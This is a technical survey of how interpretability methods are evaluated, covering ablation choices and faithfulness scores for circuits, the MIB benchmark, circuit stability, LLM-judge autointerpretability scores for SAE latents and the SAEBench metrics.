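The value that replaces a component's output changes what an ablation tests. Zeros remove everything the component contributes and can push the model into states it never normally reaches. Replacing the output with its mean, or with its value on another input (resampling), keeps whatever all the prompts share. Every Mary-and-John prompt calls for a name, so both of these methods keep the information that a name comes next. They test whether the component helps choose the right name, while zeros also test whether it helps the model predict a name at all.

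The expected result of a patching test depends on both which activations are inserted and where. Researchers can run the normal prompt and insert altered activations outside the circuit, or run an altered prompt and insert normal activations inside it. Both should reproduce the full model's answer, but in the second, the normal signal can leak through edges outside the circuit. Ablating the circuit should instead destroy the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this as a second score, completeness, on which a perfect circuit gets 0. Mueller and colleagues doubt that this score shows whether a circuit is complete, since removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance.

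### Retesting the Mary-and-John circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small by hand and reported a faithfulness of 87%. They distinguished token positions and ablated nodes outside the circuit by replacing their activations with mean activations from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

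Miller and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit in several ways. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of means lowered it, though for edges the drop was not statistically significant. Treating all token positions alike also lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their hypothesis most directly, and the median score in that test was well over 100%. Computing the means from more sentences also raised the score. Researchers also use such scores to decide which edges to include, so a different test might have led to a different circuit.

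An ablation can add information as well as remove it. When a model must identify which of three sports an athlete plays, random guessing gets 33%, and mean-ablating everything gives about the same accuracy. Resampling everything gives 0%, because the replacement activations come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport.

A high average faithfulness also doesn't show which of the model's behaviours a circuit reproduces. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the manual Mary-and-John circuit had a faithfulness of 95.6% under mean ablation but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Someone investigating why the model fails would learn little from this circuit. The result also depends on the test, since a circuit from one automatic method reproduced 51.4% of the errors under resampling.

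### The order of averaging

Researchers can average the logit differences and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores. The invented numbers below show how much the two results can differ.

| | Logit difference, prompt 1 | Logit difference, prompt 2 | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
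|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit A | 3 | 1 | 89% | 137.5% |
| Circuit B | 3.2 | 0.4 | 80% | 80% |

For circuit A, the ratio of means is (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5), or 89%. The separate ratios are 3/4 (75%) and 1/0.5 (200%), and their mean is 137.5%. Circuit A is therefore closer to 100% than circuit B when measured by the ratio of means, but farther from it when measured by the mean of the ratios.

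The second calculation gives too much weight to prompts on which the full model has almost no preference. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent and concluded that the circuit fails on many individual examples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by numbers near zero. Where the full model's effect was small, the ratios tended to be worst but the unnormalized difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller. The ratio of means avoids this problem because it weights each prompt by the size of the full model's logit difference.

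But errors of opposite sign cancel in the ratio of means. Circuit A is 1 logit too low on the first prompt and 0.5 too high on the second, while circuit B is 0.8 too low on the first and 0.1 too low on the second. Circuit B is closer to the model on both prompts, yet circuit A has the better ratio of means. Reporting the average absolute gap from the model (0.75 logits for A and 0.45 for B) would show that B is closer.

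### A true circuit that depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues also studied models with a known algorithm, built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled model, one edge carries only the position of each token. Resampling doesn't change this edge's value, because the positions are the same in every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

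An earlier study counted the edge as part of the true circuit and tested three discovery algorithms that use or approximate resampling. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit that resampling requires. All three recovered it perfectly. They had scored lower in the earlier study because it compared their results with a circuit that didn't match the resampling method.

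### How MIB scores circuits

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, MIB, settles many of these choices in advance. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered prompt (a counterfactual input) that supplies the replacement activations, so entrants cannot pick a favourable one. Final scores come from a private test set, which for the Mary-and-John task uses names and objects that are absent from the public data. Faithfulness is

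f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, the full model N, or the model with everything ablated, ∅.

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model do the task, and others want every component that affects the task, including those that hurt. MIB has a separate metric for each:

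CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

Here k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit, from 0 to 1. For CPR (circuit performance ratio) higher is better, and for CMD (circuit-model distance) 0 is best. If a method's circuits had f = 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be high, at 1.5, but its CMD would be 0.5 because the circuits overshoot the full model's performance. In practice, MIB measures f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. Integrating over size removes the need to choose a cut-off, so a method cannot win through a lucky choice.

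To compare circuits made of different units, MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges and part of a node as the corresponding fraction of those edges. If a circuit keeps 192 of the 768 neurons in a component with ten outgoing edges, those neurons count as 10 × 192/768 = 2.5 edges.

CMD's integral gives little weight to small circuits. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be only about 0.03, as good as several leading scores on GPT-2. A method that recovers nothing up to half the edges scores about 0.75, the same as random circuits. CMD therefore separates good methods from useless ones well, but two methods with scores of 0.02 and 0.03 could differ greatly on the small circuits that people can read.

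The table gives some of the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the fast approximation that multiplies the change in an activation by the output's slope. EAP-IG averages the slope over several steps between the altered and normal prompts, and NAP-IG does the same for nodes. The last column, for the model with a known circuit, gives the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

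| Method | CMD, names, GPT-2 | CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | CPR, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
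| NAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 0.62 |

Exact edge patching, which ablates every edge in turn, had the best CMD on GPT-2. It did far worse than EAP-IG on Qwen-2.5, even though EAP-IG only approximates it, and it scored below random on the known circuit. Anyone comparing the methods on GPT-2 alone would have chosen exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results suffered because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. They also note that ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. This second explanation is incomplete, because EAP has the same weakness and a method that considers many edges at once did not perform best overall either.

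The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of methods. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, EAP-IG does better than NAP-IG on CMD but clearly worse on CPR. The two metrics are computed on different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues select the edges or nodes with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

### Searching and testing with the same ablation

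MIB evaluates every circuit with counterfactual values, which could favour methods that also search with them. On GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means, and 0.30 with "optimal" values, which are constant vectors trained to do as little damage as possible. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do best, because searching with them resembles the evaluation.

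Scoring against the known circuit provides a partial check because it compares edges with a list and involves no ablation. EAP did slightly better there with means (0.78) and optimal values (0.77) than with counterfactual values (0.73). This is only one small model, but it gives no sign that searching with counterfactual values finds truer circuits in general. Using the same ablation for search and scoring did not always improve CPR. For the names task on Qwen-2.5, EAP scored 0.71 with means and 0.26 with counterfactual values.

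Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, instead varied the ablation used in the evaluation. They randomly swapped some parts of published circuits to produce many circuits of equal size, then checked how often faithfulness favoured the circuit in a pair that did worse on new prompts. In a task about completing a range of years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. However, they also used resampling to measure performance on the new prompts, which gave it the same advantage that counterfactual search has in MIB.

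Even with this advantage, resampling produced misrankings. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Some of these cases may arise because faithfulness here compares whole probability distributions, while the performance score counts answers. But when Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the model's original signals, 96 were reversed. This suggests that the replacement values themselves disturb the components inside the circuit.

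Zero ablation is not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published Mary-and-John circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation scored the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of pairs, while zero ablation did so in only 3.9%. A comparison of discovery methods should therefore score every method under more than one ablation value. If a method leads only under the value used in its search, it may lead because the search and the scoring used the same value.

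### Circuits that change between runs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search for circuits with different data and settings. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number of edges in either. When they resampled the original dataset with replacement, the average overlap was 0.561 across three models and three tasks.

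Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of single edges in GPT-2 Small and found that it varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Selecting edges with a cut-off then turns small differences in these noisy averages into different circuits.

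The lowest overlaps came from changing the settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants with the most typical circuit among them, and the overlap fell to 0.086 on the task about years and 0.071 on the names task. These circuits are tiny. On the years task, the sizes imply that a circuit with 10 edges shared 3 of them with a circuit of 28. Even if it had shared all 10, the overlap would have been only 0.36. The two circuits failed to match the full model's output on 20% and 19% of prompts, so they may be equally good accounts. On the names task, circuits with 9 and 6 edges shared one edge. But every circuit for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of good circuits.

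Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. This criterion would be a useful addition to measures of faithfulness but could not replace them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier evidence that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict how faithful they are.

### Two remedies for instability

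Wu and colleagues trace part of the problem to how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope of the output along the way. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the change in each step by the slope in that step and adds the results. This sum is called conductance.

Suppose one activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 4, then stays constant in the second half, where the slope is 0. It adds 4 to the output. CEAP gives it 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4, but EAP-IG multiplies its total change by the average slope and gives it 1 × 2 = 2. Another activation rises steadily by 1 with a constant slope of 3, and both methods give it 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks the second activation above the first, although the first contributes more. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks separate contributions correctly when they add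 up.

One test compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from a pool of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. But better scoring does not help when the model uses different circuits for different wordings. In GPT-2 Small, sentence templates for matching a verb to its subject fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, so a circuit averaged over all the templates may describe none of them well. Méloux and colleagues found much more stability under paraphrasing, with an overlap of about 0.80, but they did not paraphrase the verb task.

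Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, leave the scoring method alone and run it many times. Each run randomly deletes every example with probability p. An edge enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs (with a margin for sampling error), and edges with mixed votes stay out. The decisions that pass the threshold then provably stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, after up to r additions, removals or substitutions in the dataset:

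r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Increasing p to 0.9 gives r = 5, but each run then uses only about a tenth of the data.

On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits kept 100% accuracy with 58% fewer edges on the names task and 75% fewer on the years task. A thousand runs took about 2.4 times as long as one because the runs share computations. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ separately for each language task and reported the best setting, which may account for some of the gain. The guarantee covers only edits to the dataset, so a different ablation value could produce a different circuit. A stable circuit can still be wrong, so the case for certified circuits depends on their accuracy as well as the proof.

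### The BlackboxNLP shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe an open competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect switched between positive and negative. This method got a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen-2.5 for the names task, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where plain EAP-IG gets 0.14. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and got the best CPR on the names task with GPT-2, 2.43 against 1.89 for the first team. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. The teams left many combinations of model and task untested, and the competition did not compare computing costs.

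Some of the reported gains may be smaller than they look. Arad and colleagues present their results as scores on the private test set, but their baseline numbers match those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public one. On GPT-2, exact edge patching has a CPR of 2.30 on the public set and 2.39 on the private one, so the averaged method's lead over it shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04 with the private baseline.

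### Testing what a feature represents

MIB's second track tests whether part of an activation vector holds a particular variable. The researchers first write down an algorithm that the model might use. An algorithm for addition might have a variable for carrying the one, which is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 exceeds 9, and 0 for 30 + 47. If certain features hold this variable, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Faithfulness in this track is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

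Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the activation vector that make these swaps succeed. The other methods learn only which ready-made units to swap, such as the vector's individual entries, which MIB calls neurons, or the latents of public SAEs. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives the average percentage over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
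|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, science questions, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer letter, science questions, Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carrying the one, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in all four rows, but it is the only method that builds its directions from examples of the variable, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that don't use such examples. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is more even because both use the same selection procedure, and the latents are not generally better. The ranking here also depends on how scores are aggregated across layers. For the answer letter, swapping the whole vector scores highest if we count only the best layer,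 although it does nothing to isolate the variable.

This result counts against these SAEs for this purpose, but Mueller and colleagues did not search settings exhaustively for any method. They also kept each SAE's reconstruction error from the original prompt during a swap, so any information about the variable that the SAE failed to reconstruct stayed at its old value. A low score for every method may also mean that the model does not use the proposed variable. Gemma-2 was at chance on carrying the one, possibly because it splits numbers into single digits.

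In the shared task, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1, with a city's continent as the variable, DAS scored 75, the team's simpler version scored 84, and its more flexible version scored 83. But a flexible enough function can compute a variable that the model never represents, so the swaps may succeed because of what the function learned. Arad and colleagues therefore call for more controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

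## Scores from language-model judges

The swap tests in MIB start from a variable that researchers have already named, such as carrying the one in addition. Most latents have no name, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of them, too many for people to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore use one language model to describe each latent and another to test the description. The result of that test is the latent's autointerpretability score.

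The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. SAE researchers adopted the method, and many now use average scores to compare SAE designs.

### From activating text to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version with four steps.

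1. Run the model on a large body of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages in which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give a second model, the judge, the description and some new passages, and ask where the latent fires.
4. Compare the judge's answers with the real activations.

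The description depends on which passages the explainer is given in the second step. Explainers given only passages with the strongest activations produced narrow descriptions that failed on weaker ones. Those given passages from the whole range of strengths sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful.

The third and fourth steps have several versions. In simulation, the judge predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). In detection, the judge predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. A judge that is right about 8 of 10 activating passages and 9 of 10 others scores 0.85, the average of 0.8 and 0.9. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge assesses whether they fit the description.

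*FADE* (2025) proposes purity as one of four complementary metrics. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains, the judge rates how well each passage fits the description (0, 1 or 2), and the researchers discard the 1s. They rank the remaining passages by the latent's real activation and check whether the fitting ones come first. If the ratings in that order are 2, 2, 0, 2, 0, the share of fitting passages up to each 2 is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Purity is the average of these shares, 0.92.

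The choice of non-activating passages can change which description scores higher. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose half the activating passages contain "don't stop" and half contain "won't stop". If the other passages are random text without the word "stop", a perfect judge gives the broad description a detection score of 1.0 and the narrow one 0.75. If the other passages all contain phrases like "please stop", the broad description drops to 0.5 and the narrow one stays at 0.75. Paulo and colleagues list the selection of non-activating examples as a part of their method that needs more work.

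They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores agree with human ratings to some extent, but they measure the description and the latent together, so a clear latent with a bad description gets a low score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the description.

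### Measuring agreement between runs

The usual way to estimate the reliability of a score is the intraclass correlation (ICC). For k runs,

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

W is the variance of each latent's scores across runs, averaged over latents. B is k times the variance of the latents' average scores. In the invented example below, two metrics each score three latents twice, and both give the same scores in the first run.

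| Latent | Run 1, both metrics | Run 2, metric P | Run 2, metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

For metric P, B is 0.18 and W is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.175/0.185, or 0.95. For metric Q, B is 0.035 and W is 0.102, so the ICC is −0.49. Both metrics have the same averages, but only P keeps the latents in order. A true share of variance can't be negative. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes a negative value as simply a bad estimate, which can occur by chance when there are few subjects.

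For researchers who only want the best few latents, the overlap between top-k lists matters more. The Jaccard index, used earlier for circuits, can measure it. Suppose two runs score 250 latents and their top-ten lists share four. The lists contain 16 different latents, so the index is 4/16 = 0.25. For random lists drawn from N latents, the index is approximately k/(2N − k), here 10/490 = 0.02. The lift is the observed index divided by the random one, about 12 in this case. A lift of 1 means that the lists agree no better than chance.

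### Pipeline choices against SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues used both statistics to test how much the scores depend on the procedure. They studied Pythia-160M, a very small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They aimed for about 250 latents per experiment and changed one choice at a time:

- the corpus (a general collection called the Pile, cleaned web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
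- the draw, meaning which 10 of a latent's 100 most activating texts they used (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

The table gives the ICC for each choice, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The paper counts values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or above as good.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
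|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the steadiest metric overall, though fuzzing is steadier across draws. No metric reaches 0.5 when the corpus or the draw changes. Rewording the description affects scores much less, except for fuzzing.

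They then compared these choices with the design of the SAE (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or standard). For simulation on Pythia, the text reports that the draw alone accounts for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The detailed table gives 50% and 2%, which supports the same conclusion. Design mattered most for detection on Apertus (11% in the text, 15% in the table), but the corpus still accounted for about half of the variance.

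The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws of texts. The pattern was almost the same on Apertus, with averages of 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If each latent's texts had been an independent random sample, these averages over 150 or more latents should have differed by only a few hundredths. Something must have shifted the scores of all the latents in a draw together. A shared random seed may have picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100 texts.

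This matters for the ICC because, for draws, van der Ben and colleagues used a version that assumes no such shifts. Liljequist and colleagues show that this version is misleading when a whole run moves up or down. A rough correction using the published averages and standard deviations raises the Pythia values for simulation and purity from just below zero to about 0.12, which is still poor. The lift, which compares only rankings within each draw, also stays near chance for simulation, at 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus for the top ten. The evidence therefore still supports the claim that single latents get unstable scores, but the 59% may reflect these five draws as much as random draws in general.

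Some of the instability may also come from how they implemented the metrics. They define simulation as a prediction for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. A correlation over a handful of texts would be much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens. Their fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50, so there was little real difference between latents for the ICC to detect. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per latent when they compared ways of writing descriptions. The eight fuzzing scores they print as examples range from 0.56 to 0.88. Fuzzing might be more reliable with a procedure like theirs.

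### Steady averages, unsteady latents

The average detection score can hide instability. Across the five draws on Pythia, it stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the ICC was only 0.18. The lift of 2.09 means that two top-ten lists shared less than one latent on average, compared with about nine when only the wording of the description changed.

The average score stays steady because errors in different directions cancel over hundreds of latents. But someone who picks only ten latents to steer a model, include in a circuit or inspect by hand would get almost entirely different ones from another draw. Detection scores are based on yes-or-no answers for ten activating and ten other texts, so they change in steps of 0.05, which is about their standard deviation within a draw. Many latents will therefore be tied, and the order among tied latents is arbitrary.

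Comparing the descriptions does not reveal how much the simulation scores vary. For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the texts used for scoring caused the variation, since the description hardly changed.

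A researcher who only compares SAE designs can tolerate more noise in the scores of single latents, but the differences between designs are also small. On Pythia, Matryoshka beat BatchTopK on detection by 0.678 to 0.657, a gap of 0.021, while the averages for a single SAE differed by 0.018 between draws. BatchTopK won on simulation by 0.682 to 0.602. Both results were reversed on Apertus, where Matryoshka won on simulation and BatchTopK on detection. The Apertus SAEs also differed in dictionary size and training time, so design may not be the reason for the reversal. Whatever the reason, a paper that used one model and one metric could have reported either design as more interpretable.

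### Noise or specialisation

A low ICC across draws, explainers or wordings reflects noise, because those choices are arbitrary, but a low ICC across corpora can also come from real specialisation. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a neuron often shared a clear pattern within one dataset, but that the pattern changed in another.

Van der Ben and colleagues give examples of both stable and unstable latents. One latent's description was about bacteria and infections on the Pile and about computer viruses on code, and a general notion of infection would explain both. Its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another latent scored 0.81 on the Pile, where its description was about products and services, but 0.44 on Wikipedia, where its description was about disclosures and directives. This second latent may have several meanings,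 or the Wikipedia sample may have contained few good examples of its main meaning.

The top-ten lists for simulation overlapped less than chance would predict, even between the Pile and C4, the two general collections. But changing the corpus also changes which texts are used for each latent, so part of this corpus effect comes from sampling. Scoring two separate samples of the Pile would show how large that part is.

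The corpus also determines which latents get a score. Requiring ten activating texts removed about half of the Apertus latents, so two papers that use different corpora may average over different kinds of latent.

### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a Stability Check before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one choice, by default the draw because it takes the fewest resources to repeat. The metric passes if its ICC is at least 0.5, and the selection of latents passes if the top-k lift is at least 2. In their experiments, all four metrics fail on ICC when the draw changes. Fuzzing passes on lift, and detection narrowly passes on lift for the top ten latents on Pythia.

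The thresholds suit someone selecting latents, but they omit the most useful number for comparing designs, which is how much an SAE's average score changes between runs. The same repeated runs are enough to calculate this change. A metric can have a low ICC and still give a steady average, as detection did.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five entries:

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
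| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw stated as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | At least one of ICC and top-k lift |

This list omits the judge, which also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B on the same descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as the judge throughout, so their results can't show how much this choice matters. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce feature splitting, tested its judge, GPT-5-mini, by comparing it with human annotators (97.3% agreement and a correlation of 0.74) and then rescoring everything with GPT-5. Even a good judge does not remove the noise from the draw, so a careful comparison needs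 to check both the judge and the noise.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested one layer per model and 100 to 267 latents per condition. They did not test every combination of choices, so they call their variance shares approximate. Above all, they measured reliability, not validity.

### High scores that say little about the description

A latent can score well and still not respond to what its description names. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly generated texts meant to activate them. Eight latents with autointerpretability scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. For three of the eight, the cause may have been the generated texts, which began immediately with the activating words. The paper also reports latents with low scores that looked interpretable to a reader and fired reliably on new text.

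A judge may not need the description to score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents. In activating passages, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In non-activating passages, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an average activating passage. The non-activating passages therefore have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating passages.

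Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks and answers "no" when the count matches the number used for non-activating passages. It scored 0.969 on tests for GPT-2 Small latents, while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. The rule had an advantage because Chen gave it the count to look for. A version that wasn't given the count still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, while the language models scored 0.844, but the comparison was inconclusive on a small set of Gemma latents.

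A Stability Check can't detect this flaw, because the scores will agree if every run contains the same giveaway. SAEs trained on randomised models can also get good scores, which is further evidence that a high score may depend little on what a model has learned.

But the judges do not seem to have relied on counting. When Chen gave both kinds of passage similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance, while a Llama judge's score changed by only 0.001. Another judge, a commercial model called Jev, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 on newly collected text with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that a judge can use the description.

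Chen also did not find that the giveaways had put latents or SAEs in the wrong order. But the test for latents was weak, because in all 200 trials it missed a giveaway that Chen had deliberately added to half of them. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the description, cutting passages at random positions, and marking both kinds of passage in the same way. For simulation, researchers should also report how well the judge predicts differences between tokens within a passage, because a judge can get part of the overall correlation just by recognising which passages are active.

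## Benchmark suites for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAE designs, has eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues built it in 2025 because researchers were comparing new designs mostly on sparsity and fidelity. Two of the metrics are autointerpretability and loss recovered, and the other six test how an SAE handles concepts that people have already labelled.

### The metrics in SAEBench

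Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled property, such as a text's language or the profession of a biography's subject. The software picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, then trains a probe on those latents alone. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, and a later version called sae-probes has 113.

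Absorption can happen when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept must activate both to represent a pig. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it needs to activate only one. SAEBench measures absorption using the first letters of words. It checks how much the latent for "starts with S" misses S words while other latents supply the missing signal.

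Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe. Its training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, so it can tell the professions apart by gender. SAEBench ablates the N latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much this improves accuracy on a balanced set of texts:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

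If ablation raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.72 and an unbiased probe gets 0.92, SCR is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each class in a group, such as five professions, and ablates the N latents that matter most for one class. The score is the drop in that class's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes. If ablating the "dentist" latents costs the dentist probe 0.12 and the other probes 0.03, the score is 0.09. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign.)

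RAVEL tests whether latents can be used to change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, it copies some latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) but still gives French as the language spoken there (the isolation score). The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

The last metric, unlearning, suppresses latents that fire on biology texts and measures how far the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology falls.

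### Why Matryoshka SAEs stood out

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data in the same order. They used one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Their main finding was that SAEs with better scores on the usual proxy metrics did not reliably score better on the rest of the suite.

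A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. Each group has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so a "mammal" latent in the smallest group must still activate on pigs even if a latent outside the group specialises in them. On Gemma, at L0 values of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL), although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better. Most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR with larger dictionaries, but Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on SCR.

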